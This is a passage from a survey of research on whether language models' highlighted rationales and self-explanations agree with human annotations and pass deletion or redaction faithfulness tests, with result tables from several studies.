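This circle may be especially hard to escape with small language models. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses versions of BERT for both the selector and the predictor, and uses a larger pair's highlights to help train a small pair. In its example, the small model mislabels a film review because the reviewer criticizes a television adaptation of the film, then labels it correctly after learning from the larger model. The paper repeats the claim that the design guarantees faithfulness, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies here too, because a selector that learns from better highlights can still compute the label first.

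### Does training on human rationales help?

Researchers who have human rationales can train the selector to imitate them as well as to help the predictor. DeYoung and colleagues did this with a BERT version of Lei and colleagues' method. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) compares that version with a model that selects whole sentences. The table gives the token F1 between each model's highlights and human rationales, with and without rationales in training.

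| Dataset | Word selector, labels only | Word selector, with rationales | Sentence selector, labels only | Sentence selector, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.737 | 0.851 |
| MultiRC | 0.000 | 0.456 | 0.209 | 0.450 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.078 | 0.153 |

When the word selector was trained without human rationales, its highlights had no overlap with them on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset. It still labelled claims about equally well, with an F1 of 0.718 compared with 0.719 when trained with rationales, so agreement with human rationales evidently made little difference to its predictions.

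The sentence selector uses one BERT model to choose the highlight and predict the label. It reads the claim with one sentence of the document at a time, and for each sentence it produces a label and a confidence. During training, errors in confident predictions count for more, so the model learns to be confident when a sentence helps it predict the label. The most confident sentence becomes the highlight and supplies the final label. The comma trick is hard to use here because the model scores each sentence without seeing the others. On FEVER, the selector reached a label F1 of 0.901, almost the same as the 0.902 of a BERT model that read the whole document.

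Part of its lead in overlap comes from how people marked the text. In FEVER they marked whole sentences, which suits a method that selects sentences. In the film reviews they marked phrases that make up about 31% of the text, so a single sentence can match only a small part of their highlights.

The sentence selector also classified film reviews badly, with an F1 of 0.533 compared with 0.901 for the full-text model. In a negative review, the writer may praise the actors for several sentences before writing that "the film ultimately fails", and a model that reads one sentence at a time can't identify which remark is the overall verdict. The selector offers a strong guarantee of faithfulness, but it only suits tasks in which one sentence can determine the label.

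Training a selector on human rationales can produce highlights that hide the model's actual reason for a label. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose "Iran" is common in negative training reviews, and the selector's computation arrives at "negative" because of it. People would avoid marking a country's name as a reason, so a selector trained to imitate them passes "disappointed" to the predictor instead, and the predictor returns "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label to "positive", but the highlight makes the error look like an ordinary misreading of "disappointed".

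Glockner and colleagues found a milder and more ambiguous effect in a version of their model that could select two sentences. On MultiRC, the model trained with human rationales often selected the same sentence as the one trained without them, plus a second. When the model judged an answer to be true, the original sentence alone gave the same label in 97% of cases and the added sentence alone in only 51%, so the second sentence seems to have been added mainly because people had marked it. For answers judged false, the figures were 79% for the original sentence and over 99% for the added one.

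### Classifying first and explaining afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the steps should be reordered so that the classifier labels the full text first. In their *predict-select-verify* design, a selector then looks for words that lead the same classifier to the same label, and the classifier is run on those words alone to verify that they do. The highlight can't cause the label or reduce accuracy, since the label already exists.

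Their design guarantees less, because it presents the highlight as evidence for the label rather than as everything the classifier used. In the review about Iran, "disappointed" would pass the check if the classifier still predicted negative when given only that word. The reader would still not learn about any role "Iran" played. Verification is in effect a sufficiency test with a yes-or-no result, and many highlights can pass it.

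Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use a related approach, which they had first published in 2023. It searches for a highlight for an existing classifier and trains no selector. Every word gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, which blends its vector with that of an uninformative padding token:

blended vector = m × word vector + (1 − m) × padding vector

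With m = 0.9, "dull" keeps nine-tenths of its vector. Because m can change gradually, the search can follow gradients, which it couldn't do if each word had to be either kept or dropped. It adjusts the mask to raise the label's score on the blended text and lower it on a second text, where each word has weight 1 − m instead of m. Two further terms keep the mask small and give neighbouring words similar values, so that the result consists of phrases.

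Brinner and Zarrieß tested this on a BERT classifier of film reviews. They calculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the correct label and averaged each score over highlights covering 5% to 95% of the words.

| Method | Token F1 with people | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input mask | 0.473 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Input mask without the phrase term | 0.447 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
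| LIME | 0.436 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.428 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

The input mask agreed best with people, partly because of the term that favours phrases. Of the methods in the table, Shapley values had by far the best deletion scores and the lowest agreement with people. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute those scores to how closely calculating Shapley values resembles the tests. That can't be the whole reason, because their own search also optimizes for what the tests measure, although it optimizes a single mask while the tests average over 19 highlight lengths. The search is slow, taking two to three minutes per text.

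Their rationalized classifier from the same year produces its highlights much faster. One model reads the full text and outputs a label together with a mask for each possible label. During training, the blended texts go back through the same model, and its output on them is used to improve the masks but not the classification. The classifier is therefore never trained to classify from highlights, so nothing in training pushes it to develop a code for them. Separate masks are useful when several labels apply, as in their second dataset, where one biology abstract can address more than one hypothesis. Brinner and Zarrieß report closer agreement with human highlights than earlier methods achieved. They also claim that this training ensures faithful highlights, but the classifier can again use any word in the text, so the claim still needs to be tested by deletion.

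## How closely do language models' highlights match those people choose?

How closely language models' highlights match those people choose depends heavily on the task. On short film reviews, agreement between models and people is not far below agreement between two people, but on one fact-checking dataset, several models did worse than randomly chosen words. One might expect language models to choose the words people would, because they are trained on many reviews, arguments and explanations written by people, whereas a select-then-predict classifier that learns from labels alone can select words nobody would mark.

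### Film reviews, forced labour and climate claims

*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) covers two tasks: judging the sentiment of film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, and finding signs of forced labour in news articles. The 2026 revision, *A Systematic Comparison*, adds a third, checking claims about the climate. It tests four open models: Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Qwen 3 (8 billion) and a Mistral model (7 billion). Each model first classifies a text without any worked examples. If the label is right, the researchers ask the model which words led to it, then use Cohen's kappa to measure how well those words agree with the human rationale.

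| Task | Kappa between models and people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 | kappa 0.64 to 0.73, depending on the language |
| Forced-labour articles | 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the sign | overlap 0.73 |
| Climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 | kappa 0.36 |

If a model and an annotator each mark five words of a 20-word review, a kappa of 0.47 means that they chose three of the same words. If each marks 30 words of a 945-word article, a kappa of 0.48 means that they share about 15 words, and a kappa of 0.12 means that they share about four. At a kappa of 0.12, an editor who relied on the model's highlights would miss most of what the annotator considered evidence.

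The climate scores are lower still, but people also agreed least on that task. Their agreement of 0.36 is only a rough comparison because it was calculated differently. The models' kappas are averages over claims, so a claim with two marked words counts as much as one with 40, and a model that misses those two words loses a lot. But leaving out the extracts a model had misclassified probably raises its average. These effects may partly cancel out, but the published averages don't show whether they do.

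Brandl and Eberle attribute much of the variation to text length and task complexity. A long article contains more words that could count as evidence, and annotators and models can reasonably choose different ones. Signs of forced labour that usually come with keywords such as "hours" are easier to locate than those that depend on a worker's circumstances. Length can't explain all of the variation, because a climate claim with its five extracts is much shorter than a typical forced-labour article, yet even the best model reached only 0.24. Whether an extract supports a claim often depends on details the claim omits, such as the period it refers to.

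The instructions may also account for some of the lower agreement on articles. Only the film-review prompt limited the number of words, so models and annotators may have highlighted different amounts of each article.

Brandl and Eberle acknowledge that the models may have seen the film-review test data in training, which is another reason those scores could be too high. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank has been public since 2013, along with people's sentiment ratings for individual words and phrases. A model that had memorized some of those ratings could use them to identify the parts of a sentence people find positive or negative, instead of inferring them from the text. The climate rationales are much less likely to have been in any training data, since Brandl and Eberle collected them for the revised study.

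### Explaining a label that someone else chose

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked models to justify the correct label, whether or not the models would have chosen it. They used 300 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, 300 claims with evidence from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and MedicalBios, a set of 100 biographies of people in five medical professions. They tested three open models (Mistral-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B) and two closed ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo).

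One version of their prompt let the model decide how many words to name, and the other asked for exactly as many as the annotators had marked in that text. For the open models, the researchers also calculated attributions from attention weights and from gradients, and kept the same number of top-scoring words. The table gives F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, with the number of words fixed.

| Source of the highlight | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
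|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 40.1 | 26.2 | 44.1 |
| Mistral-7B, gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.4 | 40.1 |
| Llama 2-7B, prompted | 45.7 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama 2-7B, gradient times input | 35.4 | 31.0 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3-8B, prompted | 43.1 | 28.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3-8B, gradient times input | 44.6 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 46.1 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 52.5 | 43.2 | 60.8 |
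| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |

Random words match people's highlights better on some datasets than on others, so similar scores on two datasets aren't equally good. GPT-4 Turbo's 43.2 on FEVER is about the same as Llama 3's 43.1 on e-SNLI, but random words score 33.9 on FEVER and only 26.5 on e-SNLI. When prompted, all three open models scored lower than random words on FEVER, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored barely higher.

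A model that interprets the text correctly can still do worse than chance on FEVER, because people marked whole passages, including words such as "on" that no one would name as a reason. One claim states that the Lincoln–Douglas debates, a series of American political debates in 1858, took place in Alton, Illinois. The human rationale was "Alton, on, October, 15", although the date has nothing to do with the claim. Mistral named "Lincoln", "Douglas", "Illinois" and "debates", which identify the topic but not the town, and scored zero. GPT-4 Turbo named "Alton", "debates", "October" and "15".

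The number of words a model returns also affects its score. If people marked a 30-word passage and a model returned only five words, all from that passage, its precision would be perfect but its recall would be one in six. Its F1 would be 29, which is below the random score. Random selection always returns the requested number of words, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues report that the models sometimes returned the wrong number of words, or words that weren't in the text. When the prompt didn't specify a number, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 29.5 on FEVER. Scores below chance therefore don't show that the models avoided the relevant passage, since they may have picked too few words from it.

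A correction for chance makes these results easier to compare with Brandl and Eberle's. If a model and the annotators both mark a share p of the words, then

kappa = (F1 − p) / (1 − p)

with F1 written as a number between 0 and 1. The random score is an estimate of p, because random words match the human ones about as often as people marked a word. By this estimate, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people is a kappa of about 0.50 on MedicalBios, 0.35 on e-SNLI and 0.14 on FEVER. For Llama 3 the values are 0.49, 0.23 and −0.08. They are approximate, since the formula holds for a single text and these are averages over hundreds, but they fit the results of the newer study: moderate agreement where the evidence is easy to recognize, and little agreement when a model has to check a claim.

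MedicalBios also suggests that text length alone doesn't determine how closely a model's highlights match people's. Its biographies are longer than the sentence pairs in e-SNLI, but a few conspicuous terms often reveal the profession. One typical biography mentions "surgical training" and the MRCS, a qualification for surgeons, and Llama 3 named exactly the words "surgical", "training" and "MRCS".

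### What do people, models and attributions highlight?

Two highlights can have the same score and contain very different words. Brandl and Eberle compared the content of human rationales, self-explanations and attributions on the forced-labour articles. The attribution methods tended to highlight structural and formatting tokens, which an annotator looking for signs of forced labour has no reason to mark. The self-explanations included these tokens less often, so they looked more like an annotator's answer.

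This does not necessarily mean the attributions are wrong. Randl and colleagues point out that methods based on gradients or attention often give high scores to punctuation and other tokens that matter for understanding language but are not specific to the task. For example, a full stop can influence how a model processes a sentence without being a reason to classify an article as evidence of forced labour.

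Self-explanations differ from human rationales in other ways. One e-SNLI pair consists of "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing." The correct label is "contradiction", and people marked "Five" and "ten". Mistral returned "Five children" and "ten children", which contains the whole human rationale but has a precision of one half. GPT-4 Turbo returned "children" and "ten". Llama 3 returned "children" and "playing", which occur in both sentences and so can't explain the contradiction. All three answers score lower because they don't match the human rationale exactly, but only Llama 3's is a poor justification.

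Recognizing some of the words that models miss requires cultural knowledge. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, collected word-level rationales for hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English. One Hindi comment says, in translation, that whoever feels offended may comment, since dogs are allowed to bark. The annotator marked the phrase for feeling offended and the words for "dogs" and "bark", all of which are insulting in this context. GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model all found "dogs" but missed the other two. Rehman and colleagues suggest that models often overlook the social and cultural side of languages with less data. A single comment can't show how common such omissions are, but they would matter to a moderator, who needs less help recognizing an explicit insult.

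### Are self-explanations or attributions closer to people?

Brandl and Eberle found that self-explanations matched the highlights people chose better than layer-wise relevance propagation did. Fayyaz and colleagues found that their attribution methods matched better than self-explanations, "especially after fine-tuning". Randl and colleagues found a better match for self-explanations.

Randl and colleagues tested Gemma 1.1 with 2 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3-8B on two tasks. In one, the models read the titles of 200 official food recalls and named the hazard, such as an allergen or bacteria. Experts had marked the words that gave the reason for the recall, usually one or two. In the other, the models classified 200 short excerpts from film reviews, each with up to six marked passages. For each text, the researchers scored every token and calculated the correlation between each explanation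 and the human annotation.

On the food recalls, both the self-explanations and gradient times input had a clear positive correlation with the experts' choices. On the film reviews, only the extractive self-explanations correlated with the human annotations, and their overlap with what people had marked ranged from exact to none. On average, the self-explanations were closer to the human choices than the attributions were in every combination of model and task.

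Part of the disagreement comes from scoring by correlation. Human rationales and self-explanations mark each word as highlighted or not, whereas an attribution gives every token a different number. An attribution could rank the annotators' four words highest and still have a correlation well below 1, because its scores also vary among the remaining words. Fayyaz and colleagues avoided this by cutting each attribution down to a highlight of the right length. Randl and colleagues also told the model how many phrases people had marked, which helped the self-explanations but not the attributions.

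Fayyaz and colleagues' results are also less one-sided than their conclusion. Before fine-tuning, gradient times input matched the human highlights better than prompting did in five of nine comparisons. Three of these were on FEVER, where the prompted models scored below chance, and two were on e-SNLI, where the margins were 0.4 and 1.5 points. On MedicalBios, where the open models classified 83% to 90% of the biographies correctly, prompting did better in all three comparisons, by between 4 and 14 points. All three studies therefore suggest that when a general-purpose model is already good at a task and has not been fine-tuned, the words it names are closer to the human ones.

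The open models did poorly on e-SNLI, a task with three labels, with an accuracy of 31% to 38%. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned them with ten passes through 5,000 labelled examples. Accuracy rose a lot, and the highlights moved in opposite directions.

| Model | Prompted, before | Prompted, after | Gradient times input, before | Gradient times input, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1 | 35.3 | 40.5 | 42.7 |
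| Llama 2-7B | 45.7 | 44.3 | 35.4 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3-8B | 43.1 | 30.0 | 44.6 | 49.2 |

After training, Llama 3 was a much better classifier, but the words it named were now hardly closer to those people chose than random words, which score 26.5. Fayyaz and colleagues infer that classifying and explaining work largely independently in these models. The attributions trace the computation behind the label, which relies more on the words people consider relevant as it improves. The self-explanation comes from a separate prompt that the training didn't cover. Intensive training on one-word answers may simply have made the models worse at following other instructions.

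This pattern had exceptions. On FEVER, fine-tuning raised the score of Llama 3's prompted highlights from 28.8 to 32.6 but barely changed the scores of the other two models. It also had little effect on prompted highlights for MedicalBios, where accuracy had less room to improve. Fine-tuning brought the highlights from gradient times input closer to those people chose in eight of the nine cases, all except Llama 2 on MedicalBios. After fine-tuning, this method matched people's choices better than prompting did in seven cases.

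The choice between the two kinds of highlight should therefore depend on how the classifier was made. For a chatbot that labels texts without extra training, the self-explanation will usually look more natural. Fine-tuning a small open model for one task may make it worse at naming words, and an attribution may then look more sensible.

### Highlights for wrong answers

In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) separately scored the highlights that models give for their own mistakes, which are the ones a user would most like to have. Neither Brandl and Eberle nor Fayyaz and colleagues compared these highlights with people's choices. Elbakian and Carton gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro two worked examples for each label, asked for quotations as evidence and then for the label, and compared the quotations with human evidence on samples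 of 300 texts from five datasets. The table shows the F1 of GPT-4's evidence.

| Dataset | Task | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Find personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| SciFact | Check a scientific claim against an abstract | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| MultiRC | Judge an answer to a question about a passage | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Evidence Inference | Find the outcome of a clinical trial | 0.62 | 0.38 |
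| HealthFC | Check a health claim against medical evidence | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The two largest drops are partly due to how the data were annotated. People marked nothing in comments that weren't attacks, so if GPT-4 wrongly calls a harmless comment an attack, every word it quotes counts as an error. Consistent with this, its precision on comments it misclassified was 0.18, while its recall was still 0.92. SciFact has a similar problem with abstracts that contain no evidence either way. In MultiRC, where the text normally does contain evidence, the drop is much smaller, and Gemini's evidence scored 0.67 whether its answer was right or wrong.

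Even so, GPT-4's agreement with people was no higher on wrong answers than on right ones in any of the datasets. Brandl and Eberle's kappas cover only correct answers, so they are probably higher than they would be across all of a model's answers. The difference should be small for film reviews, which these models seldom get wrong, and larger for climate claims.

With long documents, the models often failed to return any valid quotations. On Evidence Inference, whose full articles run to thousands of words, this happened for 40% of the texts with GPT-4 Turbo and 25% with Gemini. The scores above exclude these failures.

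### Do larger models choose more human words?

GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people more than any of the smaller models did on all three of Fayyaz and colleagues' datasets, although it led Llama 3-8B by less than one point on MedicalBios. This comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4 Turbo's size and the model differs from the open models in many other ways. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier experiments to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and a third task, and again found that self-explanations largely correlate with human judgement.

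The clearest evidence on model size comes from a September 2026 study by Kalyvas and colleagues, who compared ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They asked each model to edit a text so that the model's own label for it would change, then calculated the share of the edits that fell inside a human rationale. This measures only precision, so a model isn't penalized for leaving some of the evidence unedited. The table averages results over three wordings of the request.

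| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| e-SNLI | Llama 3 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| e-SNLI | Qwen 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

People marked about 31% of the text in these film reviews, so randomly placed edits would score around 0.31, and the smallest models did hardly better. The share rose by about three percentage points with each doubling of model size, but not evenly. With the simplest prompt, Qwen's score on film reviews rose from 0.33 at 7 billion parameters to 0.54 at 72 billion, while its score on e-SNLI stayed at about 0.50. Most of the improvement with size on e-SNLI had occurred by 7 billion parameters.

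Even the largest models made around half their edits outside the human rationales. Some of those edits may be harmless, since changing "dull" to "gripping", for example, can require changes to the surrounding grammar. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The wording of the request made as much difference as a large increase in model size. Of the three versions tested, the one that had the model first list the words behind its label and then change only those words put the highest share of edits inside human rationales in 15 of 20 cases. For Llama 3.1-70B on film reviews, it raised that share from 0.44 with the plain request to 0.58. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters with the plain request raised it only from 0.36 to 0.44.

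## Does the answer change when the words a model names are removed?

In most of the tests below, language models usually kept the same label after researchers removed the words the models had named, although results varied a great deal with the model and the task. It is harder to say how much this counts against the explanations, because researchers designed deletion tests for classifiers that give a probability for every label, and a chatbot may give only an answer.

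### Removing words by ChatGPT's own scores

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tried to apply the standard measures to ChatGPT. They took its scores for every word in 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, removed words in order from highest score to lowest, and tracked the confidence that ChatGPT wrote next to its label. They did the same with word rankings from occlusion and LIME.

| Order | Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Labels flipped by removing the top word | Share of words removed before a flip (lower is better) |
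|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label first | Self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 56% |
| Label first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 56% |
| Label first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 64% |
| Explanation first | Self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 55% |
| Explanation first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 50% |
| Explanation first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 57% |

No method was best overall. Removing the word that occlusion ranked highest changed the label most often, but occlusion ranks words by testing the effect of removing each one. Huang and colleagues concluded that self-explanations could replace LIME with less computation, since the model produces them along with its answer and needs no extra queries.

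That conclusion needs a baseline score for randomly ranked words, which the study doesn't have. ChatGPT's best comprehensiveness score, 0.27, is not far above the 0.22 that random rankings scored with Zhou and Shah's RoBERTa classifier on similar sentences. The two models respond to deletions very differently, so this comparison proves little, but it leaves open whether any of the three rankings was much better than chance.

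Asking only for a list of the most important words didn't show which method was most faithful either. The lists had the best sufficiency in both orders (0.25 and 0.27), while LIME had the best comprehensiveness. Accuracy was five points lower than when the model scored every word, at 83% with the label first and 80% with the list first.

The three rankings had similar scores but disagreed strongly about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that the measures may not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods may be mediocre and have missed a much better explanation. Their data give the first possibility a lot of support.

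One problem is that ChatGPT's scores were coarse. Even when it explained after classifying, which gave finer scores than explaining first, it used only 5.69 distinct values per sentence on average. Most words were therefore tied, and the researchers broke ties at random, so much of the removal order did not come from the explanation. They tried to get finer scores by putting worked examples in the prompt, but ChatGPT copied scores from the examples. If "the" had a score of 0.163 in an example, it tended to get 0.163 in the new sentence as well.

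The confidence figures were just as coarse. Removing a single word left ChatGPT's confidence exactly the same for 82.6% of words when it explained first, and for 54.5% when it gave the label first. With the explanation first, occlusion could give a non-zero score to only about three words in an average sentence, and the order of the rest was arbitrary. That alone would make occlusion disagree with the other methods.

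One review called a film "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." ChatGPT's confidence was 0.90. It fell to 0.80 when "greatest" was removed, and was still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies." remained. It fell to 0.50 only when "One" was also removed. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model fills in missing words or treats the gaps as typing errors. Both explanations are plausible here, since "One of the" before "movies" nearly always introduces praise.

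The figure ChatGPT gave may not have meant the same thing each time. It was 0.70 for a negative review of a story that "flattens instead of sharpens" and 0.00 for another negative review, about "a hideous, confusing spectacle". Unless the model misread the first review, 0.70 looks like confidence in the label "negative" and 0.00 like a score for how positive the review is.

### Asking again in a new session

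Madsen and colleagues, in their 2024 study of self-explanations, gave up on confidence figures and used only the label. For a film review, their check works like this:

1. The model classifies the review as positive, negative, neutral or unknown.
2. In a separate session, it lists the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
3. A program replaces those words in the review with the marker "[REDACTED]".
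4. In another new session, the model classifies the redacted review, with the same prompt as in step 1.

The explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the review once the words it named are removed. This standard is strict, but it matches the prompt in step 2.

The new session is necessary because a chatbot's answer depends on the whole conversation. If the conversation still contained the original review and its label, the model could repeat the label without using the redacted text. The marker keeps the sentences grammatical, and the classification prompt includes a note that some words may be missing. For Llama 2-70B, mentioning the marker in the prompt hardly affected accuracy on complete texts.

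The "unknown" option matters because a model limited to two labels will give one of them even when no evidence is left. When Randl and colleagues masked every word of their film reviews, the label flipped only half the time. Gemma-2B labelled all the blank reviews negative, so its label for a negative review could never change, and Llama 3-8B's output mentioned that the review was missing in just 19% of cases. If the model must choose between two labels, even an explanation that covers all the evidence can fail the test about half the time.

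In step 2, Madsen and colleagues give the model the review again without its earlier label. Their standard prompt asks which words determine the sentiment, not which words determined the model's answer. They also tried asking what "you" or "a human" would need to classify the review, which made little difference to the share of Llama 2-70B's explanations that passed. A pass is therefore not evidence that the model retained information about how it reached the label.

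### Which explanations passed

Madsen and colleagues tested five open models from 2023 on four tasks: classifying film reviews (IMDB), deciding whether one text implies another (RTE), answering multiple-choice questions about short stories (MCTest), and answering questions about where a character is in a very simple artificial story (bAbI-1).

Llama 2-70B's lists of words were faithful only on RTE and bAbI-1. On film reviews, Mistral-7B did far better than every other model, including those with several times as many parameters. Llama 2-7B and Falcon-7B did very poorly. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones from the same family, but Falcon was an exception on some tasks.

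The ranking changed with the type of explanation. On film reviews, Llama 2 did best when it rewrote the review to reverse its sentiment, Mistral when it listed words, and Falcon-40B when it blanked out the words itself. Testing only one type could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about a model's explanations in general.

Some of the variation between tasks probably has little to do with how well a model can explain its own behaviour. As Madsen and colleagues point out, a bAbI-1 question depends on only two words, a person and a place, so a model that names both has removed everything relevant. A film review may contain a dozen complaints, and the model has to list them all to pass. Mistral succeeded on film reviews, but a model could also pass without singling out the words that mattered, by listing a large part of the review or by answering "unknown" whenever it sees a few redactions.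 The study did not redact the same number of random words for comparison, which would have separated these possibilities.

### Two failures that are not alike

In one failure from Madsen and colleagues' study, Llama 2-70B was given a review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The reviewer calls the film "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time", and complains that it seems to be set in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent. The model classified the review as negative and named "awful" and "worst", but it still answered "Negative" when both words were redacted.

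When the same model did the redacting, it blanked out Kelly's surname, "America" and "Irish" from the review. It left "awful" and "worst" in place and again answered "Negative".

Both explanations count as unfaithful, but they are wrong in different ways. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) names two kinds of error in reasoning models' statements about which supplied information they relied on. An omission is information that influenced the answer but is missing from the statement, and a false attribution is information that the statement includes but that had no influence. "Awful" and "worst" look like a correct list with omissions, because the complaints about the setting and the accent were enough for a negative label. The surname looks like a false attribution. The check can't distinguish the two errors because it records only whether the model can still classify the text. A fall in the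 label's probability might have shown that "awful" and "worst" had a large effect.

Comparing the two types of explanation also tested whether the redaction marker itself affected the results. A program inserts the marker when the model lists words, whereas the model writes the redacted text itself for the other type. Llama 2-70B's results were nearly identical for both. Madsen and colleagues reason that text a model has written can't be unusual for that model, so they conclude from the similar results that masking caused no problems for the lists.

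The similar pass rates are only partly reassuring. They don't mean the explanations were similar, as the Ned Kelly review shows, and a model can write a strange text when told to. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model may pick up on patterns in text it wrote and may prefer its own writing, so self-redacted text isn't a neutral standard for comparison. The two types also gave different results for Falcon-40B, with redactions doing much better on film reviews.

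### Why a failed check is weak evidence about ability

A failed check shows that one explanation, from one prompt, left out something the label depended on. A different prompt might have produced a better list, so Madsen and colleagues treat failures as less informative than passes and say that their results don't prove that models are unable to explain themselves. They varied the wording in several ways, and Llama 2-70B's results barely changed, so its failures are unlikely to come from the wording of one prompt. But they ran each prompt only once, so another run might have produced a different list.

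Whether a model can't explain its answers faithfully or just didn't for a particular prompt matters less to chatbot users, who ask in whatever words occur to them and rarely check the reply. Madsen and colleagues consider it a significant problem if even one natural prompt produces unfaithful explanations, which seems right for a product the public uses.

A second limitation is that the researchers tested only texts the model had classified correctly. They had a good reason to do this for counterfactuals. Suppose a model classifies a positive review as negative, and a researcher working from the correct label asks it to make the review negative. The model could return the text unchanged and still classify it as negative, so the explanation would pass the test without explaining anything. Lists of words don't have this problem, but the researchers excluded misclassified texts there too.

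As a result, the pass rates exclude texts the models misclassified, and they are hard to compare between models. Several models were inaccurate on several tasks, so each model was tested on a different set of texts, and a weak model may have been tested mainly on easy ones.

### Later tests

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, repeated the check on two versions of Tulu 2, a model built on Llama 2, but asked for exactly one word so that no model could pass just by naming more words. Although they mainly wanted to improve explanations through training, they also measured the models before that training.

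| Task | Tulu 2-7B | Tulu 2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 12.0% | 14.0% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 19.9% | 17.7% |
| Topic of news headlines | 24.8% | 18.5% |

The figures are the share of answers that changed when the named word was redacted. Low figures are to be expected because few labels depend on a single word. Doi and colleagues also used a form of occlusion to find the most influential word in each of 1,000 tweets. Redacting that word changed 34.2% of the 7B model's answers, compared with 12.4% for the word the model named. For the 13B model, the figures were 30.4% and 13.4%. With only two labels, no other choice of word can change more answers, so about a third is the most that any method could achieve. The words the models named changed a little over a third of that maximum for the 7B model and somewhat less than half for the 13B model.

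When the prompt allowed any number of words, the untrained models' explanations passed more often, at 21.6% and 23.4%. This supports holding the number of words equal. But the prompts didn't allow "unknown", so some explanations probably failed because the model repeated its original label as a guess.

Doi and colleagues also found that the untrained models were bad at redacting text themselves. Out of 5,000 tweets, the 7B model produced usable one-word redactions for only 886, but usable one-word answers for 4,600. Comparisons between listed and self-redacted words can therefore rest on very different sets of texts.

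The closest test on much newer models comes from database research. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1-8B whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. Each model also scored every field or word for its importance. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, plotted the model's F1 at each step, and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means that F1 fell sooner and the explanation was better.

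Self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, depending on the model and the prompt. Methods that find important words by repeatedly altering the records did better, all scoring below 0.1. ChatGPT-5 gave the most faithful explanations of the three models. So newer models still name words that matter less than others in the same text. The gap may not be the same size for film reviews, because a single model number can decide the answer in a product listing.

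Teofili and colleagues also compared the faithfulness of explanations for right and wrong answers. ChatGPT-5's and Llama's explanations were about equally faithful for both. Claude's score was worse on wrong answers, by 0.47 or 0.48 with two of the prompts, but by only 0.09 when the prompt included worked examples. These gaps may be unreliable because Claude made few errors on several datasets, and F1 is an awkward measure for answers that were wrong before anything was removed. Still, testing only correct answers could have made Claude's explanations look considerably more faithful than they were.

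Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) reversed the test in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* They first found words whose removal changed a model's output, then asked the model whether removing them would change it. Two Qwen 3.5 and two Gemma 3 models reasoned step by step through maths problems and general questions. When deleting one word of the reasoning changed the next word, the Qwen models wrongly predicted no change in 31% to 80% of cases, and the Gemma models in 11% to 46%. The larger model in each family was generally no better than the smaller one.

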